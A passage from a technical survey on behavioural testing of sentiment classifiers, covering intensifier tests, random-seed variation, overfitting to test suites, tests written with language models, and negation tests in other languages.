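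|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive | 1.39 | +0.81 | −0.90 |
| Ignores degree words | 1.39 | 0 | 0 |
| Near the ceiling | 4.60 | −1.65 | +1.21 |

All three classifiers passed the original tests, but they now look very different. The classifier with scores near the ceiling reacts most strongly, and both reactions go in the wrong direction.

A tester using log-odds must choose a new tolerance. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026), a behavioural study of Google's Gemma 4 model, measures effects in nats (natural-log units) and treats those between −0.15 and 0.15 as trivial. A log-odds shift of 0.15 would raise a probability of 0.80 to about 0.823, but 0.99 only to about 0.991.

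The study also uses a statistical test that would suit degree words. It counts an effect as trivial only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.15 and 0.15, and none of the study's ten conditions met this standard. Applying the test to pairs with and without "very" could provide evidence that a classifier ignores the word, which a pass on CheckList's test can't do.

Log-odds need precise probabilities. If a service rounds to two decimals and returns 0.99, it might have computed anything from 0.985 to 0.995, a range of about 1.1 nats, which is larger than either reaction of the responsive classifier. More importantly, log-odds remove the ceiling but still measure confidence, so it is still unclear whether "very good" should make a two-label classifier more certain.

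### Using labels and scores that express strength

Luz de Araujo and Roth suggest testing intensity only on tasks with numeric or fine-grained labels. Star ratings are one example, and the probabilities below are invented for a hypothetical classifier that predicts one to five stars.

| Sentence | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars | Average stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The food is good | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3.91 |
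| The food is very good | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 4.31 |

The last column gives the average star rating, weighted by probability. "Very" raises this average by 0.40 and changes the most likely rating from four stars to five. Merging four and five stars into "positive" would give that label a probability of 0.80 for both sentences. A two-label classifier that gave 0.80 for both would therefore not be making a mistake, because its labels don't distinguish four stars from five.

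Star ratings have a ceiling too, since a sentence that already gets five stars can't be rated higher. A regression model, which outputs a number instead of a label, can make finer distinctions. If it were trained on people's ratings, a tester could compare how much "very" changes its output with how much it changes people's ratings, and ignore differences too small for people to notice.

A model can also output strength and uncertainty separately. The model in *The Inner Sentiments of a Thought* (2023) predicts a distribution of possible sentiment scores while a sentence is still unfolding. The centre of the distribution shows how positive the sentence is likely to be, and the spread shows how uncertain that prediction is. The spread typically widens where the sentiment could go either way and narrows once later words settle it. For a classifier with such an output, changing "good" to "very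 good" should move the centre upwards, and could widen or narrow the spread.

### Label shifts in a 2016 model

Researchers measured reactions to intensifiers on a scale with strength in it before CheckList existed. Qian and colleagues used the treebank's five grades and counted how often their network's predicted label changed when a phrase gained an intensifier. These are the changes they describe for "most":

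| Label without "most" | Label with "most" | Phrases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| negative | very negative | 21 | most irresponsible picture |
| positive | very positive | 21 | most famous author |
| neutral | negative | 13 | most plain |
| neutral | positive | 12 | most closely |

Adding "very" changed the label of 20 phrases from negative to very negative. Unlike a pass on a directional test, these counts are direct evidence of a reaction, because they come from pairs and show label changes.

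Many other phrases kept their label, and Qian and colleagues sorted them into three groups. Some, such as "most of us", contained no sentiment to strengthen. In others, such as "most traditional", they judged the intensifier too weak to justify a new label. The rest, including "most vital" and "most resonant film", were model errors. An automatic test that required every "most" to change the label would have counted all three groups as errors.

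The network had help in learning these shifts. Qian and colleagues added a penalty during training that linked the predictions before and after each intensifier through a table of numbers (a matrix) specific to that word:

prediction with "very" ≈ softmax(T_very × prediction without "very")

The network learned the matrix T_very along with its other parameters. On five-grade sentences with intensifiers, the full model was 53.2% accurate, compared with 50.0% without this penalty. On a dataset with two labels, the figures were 87.1% and 85.2%. As one would expect, the gain was larger with five grades, which express strength, although the two datasets differ in more than their labels.

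## Retraining the model: random seeds and learning from the tests

Qian and colleagues improved their network's handling of intensifiers by deliberately changing its training, but training can also produce differences that nobody intended. Two people who train the same model on the same data will normally end up with slightly different classifiers. A failure rate such as BERT's 84.8% in the CheckList table might therefore apply to BERT models in general, or only to the copy that Ribeiro and colleagues tested.

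If a developer trains a classifier on sentences like the ones it failed and the new version passes, it may have learned to handle negation, or it may only have learned to recognise the kind of sentence used in the test.

### What a random seed changes

Developers usually make a sentiment classifier by fine-tuning, which means taking a network already trained on a large amount of general text and training it further on labelled sentences, such as those in SST-2. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) identifies two sources of randomness in this process: the starting values of some of the network's parameters and the order of the training data. A number called the random seed determines both, so a different seed produces a different version of the classifier.

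Khurana and colleagues measured how much the random seed matters for sentiment classification. They fine-tuned ALBERT-large, a lighter relative of BERT, on SST-2 with ten different seeds. They then repeated the ten runs with stochastic weight averaging, which averages the network's parameters from the end of each pass through the data, starting with the third. They hoped averaging would reduce the random differences between runs, so that the models would make the same mistakes.

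One copy labelled only 90.8% of SST-2's validation sentences correctly, while the other nine got between 94.2% and 95.1%. It was among the first five trained, so the team trained five more to see whether it was a fluke. None of the new copies did nearly as badly, and the team left the bad one out of the main analysis. That is reasonable for studying the typical copy, but a developer who trains only once can't tell whether their copy is an outlier.

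The remaining nine copies differed by at most eight of the 872 validation sentences. Khurana and colleagues then ran them on 18 tests adapted from CheckList to suit film reviews. On four of the tests, which used single sentiment words or plain sentences such as "I despise that director", no copy made a mistake. Failure rates varied most on the 500 sentences that put neutral words between a negator and a positive word, like CheckList's sentence about a Tuesday.

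The copies with seeds 1, 4 and 5 had the lowest failure rates on this test and on a simpler test with 1,350 negated positive sentences. Their ordinary accuracy did not predict this. Seeds 1 and 3 both got 829 validation sentences right, and seeds 2, 4 and 6 all got 824 right, but of these five only seeds 1 and 4 had the lower failure rates.

Weight averaging lowered the failure rate on the harder negation test for most seeds, but raised it considerably for seeds 7 and 9. With seed 9, the averaged model classified four more validation sentences correctly than the original, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen the version that was worse at negation.

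### How far this applies to other models

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found a larger effect with 100 copies of BERT trained on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on ordinary sentences ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%, but on a controlled test of whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", it ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

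Ordinary SST-2 sentences don't reveal this kind of variation. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, trained RoBERTa-large with five seeds. On average, two copies gave the same label to 98.1% of the validation sentences and differed on about 17. Both were right on 94.6% and both wrong on about 3.5%. Each copy got a little over 4% wrong, so on average it shared about four-fifths of its errors with a given other copy.

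These results weaken the comparison between BERT and RoBERTa in the CheckList paper, because each failure rate comes from one trained copy of the model. The 78-point gap on the "but it wasn't" sentences is probably too large to be entirely luck, but some of it could be. Luck could also have affected the result on the Tuesday sentences, where Ribeiro and colleagues' BERT failed 74.0%. In *Fast Few-shot Debugging for NLU Test Suites*, Malon, Li and Kruus (2022) ran that test on another BERT classifier trained on SST-2, and it failed 55.2%. The 19-point difference can't be attributed to the seed alone, because Malon and colleagues also counted answers differently, using only the two labels with no middle band for "neutral".

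### Whether the copies fail on the same sentences

Two copies with the same failure rate may fail on different sentences. Khurana and colleagues measured this with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for agreement among several judges, and treated the nine copies as the judges:

κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P is the share of pairs of copies that agree on a case, averaged over the cases. P_e is the share that would agree by chance, given the copies' overall failure rate. Kappa is 1 when the copies always agree and about 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance.

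| Cases | Kappa, ordinary training | Kappa, weight averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Negated positive sentences | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| Negation with neutral words in the middle | 0.108 | 0.142 |
| Opinions that change over time | 0.249 | 0.291 |
| Sentiment specific to a film genre | 0.582 | 0.660 |
| SST-2 validation sentences | 0.388 | 0.411 |

On the two negation tests, the sentences that one copy fails do little to predict which ones another copy will fail. So if a developer collects misread negations, retrains the model and finds most of those errors gone, the retrained model may be making new errors on other sentences.

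The figures probably understate how much the copies agree. On a test that swaps people's names, kappa was −0.09, which unrelated errors would be very unlikely to produce over more than a thousand sentences. A value of about −0.09 would be expected if the calculation covered only the sentences that at least one copy got wrong, which would leave out much of what the copies agree on.

The study also shows that results from a few seeds can be misleading. With the first four normal copies, averaging seemed to raise agreement on the SST-2 errors from 0.227 to 0.360, but with all nine, the gain was only 0.02.

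### Two negation tests with unreliable labels

The two negation tests that Khurana and colleagues excluded had unreliable automatic labels. One flipped the label of a review sentence whenever a program inserted a negation. But if the program turns "The film, which is set in Paris, is a delight" into "The film, which is not set in Paris, is a delight", the sentence is still praise. The other labelled every negated negative word "positive", including phrases like "not bad".

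Such faults might show up as unusually high agreement scores. On the inserted negations, kappa was 0.476 for the first five copies, far higher than on the negation tests that the team kept. One likely reason is that good classifiers correctly left their answers unchanged when the "not" didn't affect the sentiment, so the test counted the same sentences as failures for every copy.

High agreement can also mean that every copy lacks the same knowledge. On the genre test, all the copies misclassified sentences that praised a horror film by calling it terrifying. A tester can usually tell a wrong label from missing knowledge by reading a few dozen of the cases that every copy fails, which takes much less effort than training another copy.

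### How many copies to test

A company about to release a classifier only needs test results for the copy it will release. After each retraining, it should run the whole suite again, even if the data and settings are the same.

Drawing conclusions about BERT in general, or about the effect of a training method, requires several copies trained with different random seeds. If one seed in five produces a copy that handles negation badly, the chance of seeing no such copy is 0.8³, or 51%, with three seeds, 33% with five and 11% with ten. Reporting the failure rate for each seed helps, because an average of 30% could come from ten copies near 30% or from three that fail every test and seven that fail none.

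Few researchers retrain their models with several seeds. Zhou and colleagues cite a review of 85 language-processing papers that found risky use of seeds in more than half, including 24 papers that used one fixed seed. Retraining takes more compute as models get larger, and *Planted in Pretraining* describes comparisons across several seeds as rare for large models. It used three seeds in its own experiments.

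### Ten sentences are enough to pass

Malon and colleagues wanted a quick way to repair a classifier. They took the CheckList tests on which a BERT classifier did worst, used ten sentences from each for further training, and tested the classifier on the rest. On the Tuesday sentences, accuracy rose from 44.8% to 100%. The extra training took less than a minute and lowered accuracy on SST-2 from 92.5% to 91.7%. When they instead mixed the ten sentences into SST-2's 67,349 training entries and trained the original pretrained BERT on the mixture, accuracy on the test sentences was again 100%, and accuracy on SST-2 did not fall.

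*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) proposes a way to interpret such results. If a little training on a hard test set fixes the failures without lowering ordinary accuracy, the original training data probably lacked variety. If the failures remain, the model itself probably has a weakness. If ordinary accuracy falls, the test set in some way contradicts the original data. By this reading, SST-2 contained too few sentences like the Tuesday ones, and BERT was able to learn them.

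The conclusion depends on what BERT learned from the ten sentences. Every sentence in that test comes from a template and has the correct label "negative". A classifier could get 100% by learning that sentences of this shape are negative, without connecting the negator to the positive word at the end. It would then also label "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was awful" as "negative", and the test would miss the error because it has no sentences of that kind. Malon and colleagues called for test suites that don't come from templates, because templates make the behaviour too easy to learn.

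Another of their tests was harder to learn. It checks that the writer's own opinion decides the label, whatever other people think. Five of the seven training methods lowered accuracy on it from the original 61.6%. The best raised it to 77.7%, but reduced SST-2 accuracy to 88.5%. The right answer in this test probably varies from one sentence to the next, so a model can't work it out from the sentence's structure.

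### How far the gains carry over

Luz de Araujo and Roth designed their 2023 experiments to separate learning a behaviour from learning a test. They trained BERT on parts of CheckList's sentiment suite and measured the pass rate on four kinds of material:

- new sentences from the tests it had trained on
- a test left out of training, when other tests of the same capability stayed in
- a whole capability left out, such as all the negation tests
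- a whole type left out, such as all the directional tests

They repeated the training until each test had taken its turn at being left out. They also measured accuracy on 436 ordinary SST-2 sentences.

The study's published score G combines the average pass rate s with the SST-2 accuracy a, as G = 2sa / (s + a). The pass rates below, in per cent, are calculated from s = Ga / (2a − G) and are for standard training, without the extra techniques that the study also compared. Before any training on the suite, the classifier had a pass rate of 60.5% and an SST-2 accuracy of 91.7%.

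| Training | SST-2 accuracy | Same tests, new sentences | Test left out | Capability left out | Type left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, then the suite | 82.3 | 100.0 | 91.3 | 79.6 | 55.0 |
| SST-2 and the suite together | 91.3 | 97.2 | 90.7 | 71.3 | 59.2 |
| SST-2, then both together | 90.8 | 97.2 | 89.3 | 72.0 | 59.5 |

The classifier that finished its training on the suite passed nearly every test it had trained on, but it got 41 more of the 436 SST-2 sentences wrong than before. Keeping SST-2 sentences in the training mixture prevented nearly all of those extra errors. In every row, the pass rate on left-out material falls as that material becomes less like the training material, and it is slightly below the original 60.5% when a whole type of test is left out.

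The gain on left-out capabilities, from 60.5% to between 71% and 80%, suggests that some learning carries over, but part of it may come from learning how to score neutral sentences rather than from learning negation or any other skill. A classifier trained only on SST-2 fails most of CheckList's neutral sentences, but Luz de Araujo and Roth trained theirs to give such sentences a probability of about one half. A classifier that learned this from one capability could then pass neutral sentences in the others.

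Their earlier work on hate speech fits this explanation. In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) trained BERT on a suite of 3,728 cases labelled either hateful or not hateful, with no neutral label. Accuracy improved on left-out tests when related tests stayed in the training data, but it did not improve on left-out capabilities, and scores on ordinary tweets fell. The two studies differ in many other ways, so the comparison only suggests that the neutral sentences mattered.

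Leaving one test out of the training data can also do harm if a similar test with the opposite answer stays in. Luz de Araujo and Roth trained a model on pairs from a paraphrase suite, such as "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" and "Is Sophia dating Natalie?", which have the same meaning. They found that the model then had trouble with "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" and "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?", which have different meanings. Negation tests could easily cause the same problem. A classifier that trains on "not good" but never on "not bad" may learn to treat "not" as a negative word.

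Luz de Araujo and Roth advise against training on behavioural tests with current methods. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reviews work that optimises models for particular requirements. It found that most papers don't discuss how far their method applies, which makes it easy to mistake a good score on one requirement for a good system.

### Later work on training for negation

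More recent studies have trained models on negation in general instead of on a test suite. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) gave BERT and RoBERTa additional pre-training on text in which a program had added or removed negations. Across several language tasks, performance improved by 3.11% on average on items that contain negation and stayed about the same on other items. The gain is much smaller than the rise from 44.8% to 100% on the Tuesday sentences, but it is better evidence of how well the models handle negation because they had not trained on the tests.

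Training a model on one set of negations often doesn't help it with another. *Reproducing NevIR* (2025) tested search models, which find the document that matches a query, on two datasets about negation and exclusion. Most of the models improved on a dataset only after training on it. But MonoT5-base improved on both after training on either, which the paper attributes to the model's size and design.

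Variety in the training data seems to help. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) used linguists' classifications of negation to generate more diverse examples, and its models outperformed two others trained on comparable amounts of data. The kind of negator may also matter. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) reports better understanding of negation from affixes, such as the "un-" in "unhappy". None of these studies used sentiment minimal pairs, so they don't show how much a sentiment classifier would benefit.

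### Keeping templates and negators out of training

A developer who wants to train on negation and still have a meaningful test should split the sentences by template and by negator, because a random split leaves near copies in both the training and test sets. In the example below, the training data contains "I didn't love the food", "I can't say I like the flight" and many sentences of the same form.

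| Test sentence | What is new | What a correct answer could come from |
|---|---|---|
| I didn't like the service. | only the combination of words | memory of the pattern |
| I never liked the food. | the negator | some grasp of a new negator in a familiar pattern |
| The food didn't impress me. | the pattern | some grasp of "didn't" in other sentences |
| Nobody could enjoy this food. | both | the nearest of the four to general skill with negation |

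All four sentences are negative, so the training data and the left-out tests both need sentences that are not negative, such as "I didn't hate the food" and "I liked the food". Ordinary accuracy also needs checking after each round, because the classifier that passed every familiar test in the 2023 experiments had lost more than nine points on SST-2.

The left-out sentences remain useful only while the developer keeps them out of every training decision. If a developer sees that the classifier fails on "nobody", adds "nobody" sentences to the training data and reruns the test, a pass means no more than the 100% on the Tuesday sentences did. The next check then needs negators that the developer has not yet used.

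## Tests written with language models and in other languages

A template can only produce constructions its author thought of. Ribeiro and colleagues thought of "not poor" and "but it wasn't", and the Microsoft team added "I wish it was good". Longer word lists would not have added new constructions. Researchers have since tried to widen the tests. Some have a language model write sentences and then look for the ones a classifier mishandles. Others adapt the templates to languages that express negation differently from English.

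### From 100,000 sentences to twelve patterns

In *SYNTHEVAL*, Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2024) looked for weaknesses in two classifiers that output only "positive" or "negative". DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, was trained on SST-2 and scored 91.0% on that dataset's validation sentences. A large RoBERTa trained on 15 sentiment datasets scored 92.4% on the same sentences.

The team first sampled 100,000 sentences from IMDb film reviews and took five words from each. They had LLaMA2 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, continue the text from these words. They kept only the first sentence of each output, which gave them 100,000 new unlabeled sentences.

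They then used the same language model as a reference. After seeing four worked examples, it classified the new sentences, and so did the two classifiers. Each sentence got a score for disagreement:

disagreement = |p_classifier(L) − p_reference(L)|

Here L is the label with the higher probability according to the classifier. In an invented example, a classifier gives "I thought this movie was bad, but I was wrong" a 0.97 probability of being negative and the reference model gives it 0.12, so the disagreement is 0.85. The team sorted the sentences by this score and kept the top 10,000 for each classifier.

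People then searched the 10,000 sentences for frequent word sequences, read the sentences that contained them, and guessed what had caused the failures. The phrase "was blown away", for example, turned out to cause errors in DistilBERT. For each guess, they wrote a short template with a known label, filled it from word lists as in CheckList, and ran the classifier on the resulting sentences. This gives a proper failure rate because the new sentences include ones that the classifier gets right. They found twelve patterns.

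Templates couldn't capture some weaknesses. DistilBERT read a sarcastic remark about the casting of Nicolas Cage as praise, and its probability differed from the reference model's by 69 points, but the team found no way to generate ironic examples in large numbers.

### Accuracy on negated sentences

Six of the twelve patterns test negation. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The dots stand for an adjective, negative in half of the tests ("awful") and positive in the other half ("nice"), so the correct label for each pattern is "positive" in one version and "negative" in the other.

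| Pattern | DistilBERT, "positive" correct | DistilBERT, "negative" correct | RoBERTa, "positive" correct | RoBERTa, "negative" correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This book is not … | 99.79 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 99.43 |
| I don't think this book is … | 46.92 | 99.40 | 70.52 | 100.00 |
| I don't find anything … to say about this book | 38.27 | 95.04 | 100.00 | 99.77 |
| I can't find anything … to say about this book | 5.95 | 88.65 | 91.50 | 99.20 |
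| I am unable to find anything … to say about this book | 5.88 | 99.93 | 86.61 | 98.90 |
| It isn't true that this book isn't … | 0.00 | 35.08 | 76.87 | 97.52 |

Both classifiers were almost perfect on "This book is not awful" (first row), which suggests a narrower problem than the one Zhao and colleagues think these results confirm, that negation is hard for smaller models. DistilBERT did worse when the negator was farther from the adjective, and nearly all of the drop was on sentences whose correct label was "positive". A classifier that leaned towards "negative" whenever a sentence contained "don't" or "can't" would produce this pattern.

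The last row is harder to explain that way. DistilBERT labelled every "It isn't true that this book isn't nice" sentence negative, but it labelled about 65% of the "isn't awful" versions positive. Both results would follow if it often ignored "It isn't true that" and based its label on the rest of the sentence, because it nearly always classifies sentences with a plain "not" correctly.

The classifiers did even worse when the speaker revised an opinion without using "not". On cases like "I thought this book was awful. I was wrong.", DistilBERT's accuracy was 2.78% and RoBERTa's was 10.17%. Zhao and colleagues describe both classifiers as highly accurate on the reverse case, where the speaker first thought the book was nice, but their table lists accuracies of 44.84% and 57.29%, about the same as guessing.

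Each "awful" test in the table above has 1,411 sentences, made from 83 nouns and 17 adjectives. DistilBERT's 46.92% on "I don't think" corresponds to 662 correct sentences, and RoBERTa's 70.52% to 995. These counts are close to 8 × 83 = 664 and 12 × 83 = 996. DistilBERT's 5.88% corresponds to exactly 83. The most likely explanation is that the answer depended almost entirely on the adjective. DistilBERT would then have been right about eight adjectives with nearly every noun and wrong about the other nine. In that case the test is closer to 17 trials than to 1,411, and the 95% margin of error on the 46.92% is about 24 points instead of 2.6.

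### Whether "I don't think this book is awful" is positive

Zhao and colleagues count only "positive" as correct for this sentence. People's ratings of phrases like "not bad" only weakly support that, and CheckList also accepts "neutral". A three-label classifier that always answered "neutral" would score 0% by Zhao and colleagues' rule and 100% by CheckList's.

A two-label classifier can't answer "neutral", so the effect depends on how the tester treats its probabilities. With CheckList's convention, any probability of "positive" from one third upwards would pass. DistilBERT's score would then rise from 46.92% by the share of sentences to which it gave a probability between one third and one half. If half of its failures were in that range, the score would be 73.46%. The actual rise is probably much smaller, because classifiers trained on two labels seldom give intermediate probabilities,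 but it can't be calculated from the published accuracies.

A third rule would require only that the output be less negative than it is for "This book is awful". DistilBERT surely labels most plain sentences like this one negative, so the probability it gave to a positive label rose past one half in nearly all of the 46.92% of sentences it got right. It may have risen by less in many of the others. The share of sentences that pass this rule could therefore be anywhere from about 47% to 100%, and a tester can't tell whether DistilBERT ignored "don't think" or gave it too little weight.

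These doubts don't affect the comparison with the first row of the table. "This book is not awful" has the same nouns and adjectives and raises the same question about neutrality, yet DistilBERT classified it as positive 99.79% of the time. The 53-point gap must come from the change of wording. A reader might find "I don't think" slightly more hesitant than "is not", but hardly enough to turn faint praise into criticism.

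### Errors that come from the reference model

Choosing sentences by disagreement saves people from reading all 100,000, but the disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong. The reference model scored 93.0% on SST-2, barely better than the RoBERTa classifier it was supposed to expose. If x is the percentage of sentences that both get wrong, then

classifier wrong, reference right = 7.6 − x

reference wrong, classifier right = 7.0 − x

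If the two models' errors were unrelated, both would misclassify about 0.5% of the sentences, and the reference model would be wrong in 48% of the disagreements. Even if both misclassified 6%, so that most errors were shared, the reference model would still be wrong in 38% of the disagreements. These calculations use film-review sentences, and the generated ones may behave differently, but they show why people had to read the sentences before writing any templates.

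That reading removes the false alarms, but it can't recover the x per cent. When both models misread a sentence the same way, their probabilities agree, the sentence drops to the bottom of the ranking, and nobody reads it. Barnes and colleagues' collection had the opposite bias, since it contained only sentences that every classifier got wrong. Selection by disagreement is badly suited to finding constructions that small and large models both misread, which are the most useful ones a tester could find.

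The reference model also generated the 100,000 sentences, so a construction it rarely produces is unlikely to be among them.

### Other tools that use language models

Tools differ in how they divide the work between people and language models. In *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022), a language model proposes tests, and a user checks and sorts them and steers the language model towards tests that expose more failures. TestAug (2022) uses GPT-3 to write more cases for existing CheckList templates, and a filter then discards the invalid ones.

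*Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023) also uses disagreement between models to find failures. Its tool, CoDev, trains a small model on a single concept and has GPT-3 write cases where that model and the main one differ. The team tried it on a duplicate-question detector that Ribeiro and Lundberg had already repaired until new failures became hard to find. For each of six concepts, CoDev quickly found about five more kinds of bug. So when a tester stops finding failures with one method, another method may still find more.

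In *AutoTestForge* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2025), language models write the templates too, and five classifiers vote on the label of every sentence. The tool drops a sentence as too easy if all five agree with the intended label, and keeps it if three or four agree. If two or fewer agree, GPT-3.5 rewrites the sentence.

This procedure is risky for negation. Xing and colleagues illustrate their templates with "I don't think, given that I am from Brazil, that I like the flight", which resembles the Tuesday sentences that BERT mostly misclassified. If three of the five voters label the sentence positive, the tool treats it as faulty even though its label is correct, and has it rewritten, perhaps as an easier sentence.

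The voting also inflates the failure rates, which average 30.89% for AutoTestForge, 15.97% for CheckList and 17.75% for TestAug across four sentiment classifiers. Two of those classifiers, a BERT and a RoBERTa, are also among the five voters. The final filter removes only sentences that every voter got right, so it never removes one that either of these two got wrong. RoBERTa's failure rate was 4.83% on CheckList and 25.81% on AutoTestForge. Dropping 81% of CheckList's sentences, all of them ones RoBERTa had passed, would raise its rate about as much without making any test harder. AutoTestForge also adds misspellings and adversarial changes that make its sentences harder, but the rates don't show how much of the increase comes from these changes and how much from the filter. The rates also cover all the capabilities together, not negation alone.

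One comparison in the study is fairer because both sets of templates went through the same steps. Templates written by people produced an average failure rate of 32.11%, and those written by language models produced 31.51%.

### Why translated templates break

Most of these tools work in English, where a tester can change a noun or an adjective without touching the rest of the sentence. Take the template "The {THING} is not {NEG_ADJ}." with the nouns food, flight and service and the adjective "bad". In French, the correct sentences are:

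- La nourriture n'est pas mauvaise.
- Le vol n'est pas mauvais.
- Le service n'est pas mauvais.

"Nourriture" is feminine, so the article and adjective both change. A program that combined both articles, all three nouns and both adjective forms would produce 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 sentences, of which only these three are grammatical. If a classifier failed on "Le nourriture n'est pas mauvais", the tester wouldn't know whether the negation or the bad grammar caused the error.

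English puts "not" after "is", while French puts "n'" before the verb and "pas" after it. To make the affirmative partner for a minimal pair, a tester has to remove both, because removing only "n'" leaves a sentence that is still negative in everyday French.

K, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Multilingual CheckList*, filled in the English templates, translated the resulting sentences with Bing Translator, and then used a program to derive templates from the translations. The program finds where otherwise identical sentences differ and turns those places into slots. It allows several templates per English original, and in Hindi it produced about three, largely because of differences in sentence structure.

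The team compared this method with three others for testing sentiment analysis in Hindi. Six software developers, all native Hindi speakers, did the manual work, two for each method that required it. The classifier was XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, trained for sentiment only on the English dataset SST-2.

| How the Hindi templates came about | Templates | Minutes per template | Failure rate (%) |
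|---|---|---|---|
| People wrote them from scratch | 17 | 5.38 | 6.7 |
| People translated the English templates | 44.5 | 2.07 | 16.5 |
| The program extracted them and people corrected them | 86 | 1.77 | 19.7 |
| The program extracted them, with no correction | 105 | 0 | 19.3 |

K and colleagues treat a higher failure rate as a sign of a more useful suite, and they point out that the corrected and uncorrected templates gave nearly the same rate. This is somewhat reassuring, but the failures could have different causes even if the rates are similar. People had to edit or delete about a third of the extracted templates. K and colleagues describe one error that matters particularly for sentiment, in which the translator rendered "the service is poor" with "garib", a Hindi word for people who lack money. A classifier that found no complaint in the translated sentence would be correct, even though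 the test would count it as a failure.

The developers who started from scratch wrote few templates, but they used Indian names and caught more of the local context.

### Failure rates on negation in ten languages

The team then repeated the extraction for nine more languages with the same English-trained classifier. The table gives failure rates in per cent for the negation tests and for the vocabulary tests, which use sentences without a negator and serve as a rough control. Native speakers corrected the French, Gujarati and Swahili templates.

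| Language | Vocabulary | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| English (original templates) | 24.21 | 48.16 |
| French (corrected) | 21.78 | 61.25 |
| Gujarati (corrected) | 29.09 | 55.15 |
| Swahili (corrected) | 38.53 | 73.25 |
| Arabic | 46.77 | 52.08 |
| German | 38.45 | 47.56 |
| Japanese | 26.90 | 50.10 |
| Russian | 40.26 | 56.13 |
| Spanish | 29.44 | 59.41 |
| Vietnamese | 23.50 | 63.05 |

The classifier did about as well on plain French and Vietnamese sentences as on plain English ones, but 13 to 15 points worse on negated sentences than on negated English ones. What it learned from English reviews seems to have carried over better for sentiment words than for "not". The Swahili rate is the highest, but the classifier also had much more trouble with plain Swahili, so negation explains only part of that rate.

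The differences between the rates are more informative than the rates themselves, because the tests include negated neutral sentences and a classifier trained on SST-2 does badly on neutral sentences in general. K and colleagues are also more lenient than CheckList about which labels they accept. They accept "neutral" even for "This is not a great aircraft", so a classifier could pass by answering "neutral" whenever a sentence contained a negator.

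### Templates that know about grammar

*Empowering Cross-lingual Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with Typological Features* (Hlavnova and Ruder, 2023) presents M2C, a system that handles grammatical agreement inside the template. A slot can be set to agree with another slot. In the French template for "Juliette is tall", the adjective takes its gender from the name, which gives "Juliette est grande" but "Julien est grand". The tester lists the forms of each word or generates them with a program. Such programs are over 90% accurate in many languages but 23% accurate in Arabic, so Hlavnova and Ruder listed the forms by hand for their own experiments.

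English templates for negation don't always work in other languages. In Arabic, the word for "is not" changes with the gender and number of the subject, and German "kein" has to agree with the noun it negates. Swahili builds the negation into the verb, so "I like" is "ninapenda" and "I don't like" is "sipendi". An English template with a slot for the negator can't produce the Swahili form, and a Swahili minimal pair differs in its verb instead of having an extra word.

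Hlavnova and Ruder tested question answering, not sentiment, in 12 languages. In one of their negation tests, the passage says that Ahmad is an engineer and Omar is a writer, and the question is who is not an engineer. A model that ignored "not" would answer "Ahmad". The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of two Google models when given no worked examples.

| Position of the negation | mT5-XXL, English | mT5-XXL, other 11 languages | PaLM 2, English | PaLM 2, other 11 languages |
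|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the passage | 80.7 | 56.9 | 99.9 | 98.3 |
| In the question | 19.1 | 22.6 | 100.0 | 97.2 |

Guessing at random between the two names would score about 50%, so mT5-XXL's 19.1% suggests that it often chose the person the question ruled out. A single worked example raised its score to 75.2%, so the failure may have been partly about how to answer. PaLM 2 performed well, with its lowest score, 76.6%, on negated questions in Chinese.

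Some errors had nothing to do with negation. PaLM-L, a predecessor of PaLM 2, got 4.8% of the Slovak cases wrong when the negation was in the passage, but 45.7% of those errors were only wrong word forms, such as "Bohús" for the name "Bohuš". The other errors, about 2.6% of the cases, may reflect a misunderstanding. A sentiment classifier can't make word-form mistakes because it outputs a label rather than an answer in words.

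### When two negatives reinforce each other

In standard English, two negators in a clause normally cancel out, but in Spanish, Italian, Polish, Russian and many other languages they often reinforce each other, a pattern linguists call negative concord. The Spanish sentence "No me gustó nada la comida" contains both "no" and "nada" ("nothing") and means "I didn't like the food at all".

Adding "nada" to "No me gustó la comida" ("I didn't like the food") makes the complaint stronger. The second negator behaves like an intensifier, so the probability of "positive" should fall, or at least not rise. A program that sets the expected answer by reversing the sentiment once for each negator would reverse "gustó" ("pleased") twice and label the sentence positive.

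Spanish negators cancel out when each belongs to its own clause. "No es verdad que este libro no sea bueno" means "It isn't true that this book isn't good", which is praise in both languages. A Spanish suite therefore needs sentences with two negators in one clause and sentences with two negators in separate clauses, with opposite labels. Translating an English suite will supply the second kind but may supply few of the first, because English templates rarely put two negators in one clause.

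The problem also arises within English. Many people, including speakers of African American and Southern American English, say "I didn't like nothing about that hotel" as a complaint. A tester who labels the sentence positive by the rules of standard English will count a classifier's correct negative prediction as an error.

Negation data in several languages is now much easier to produce. For *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini wrote minimal pairs in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese, and the team added 100 test pairs each in Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian. The pairs are meant for studying how language models represent negation internally and have no sentiment labels. In the four main languages, each negated sentence has one clause and uses the language's most common negator. This keeps the comparison clean but leaves out sentences like the one with "nada".

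## Large language models: reacting to negation and getting the answer right

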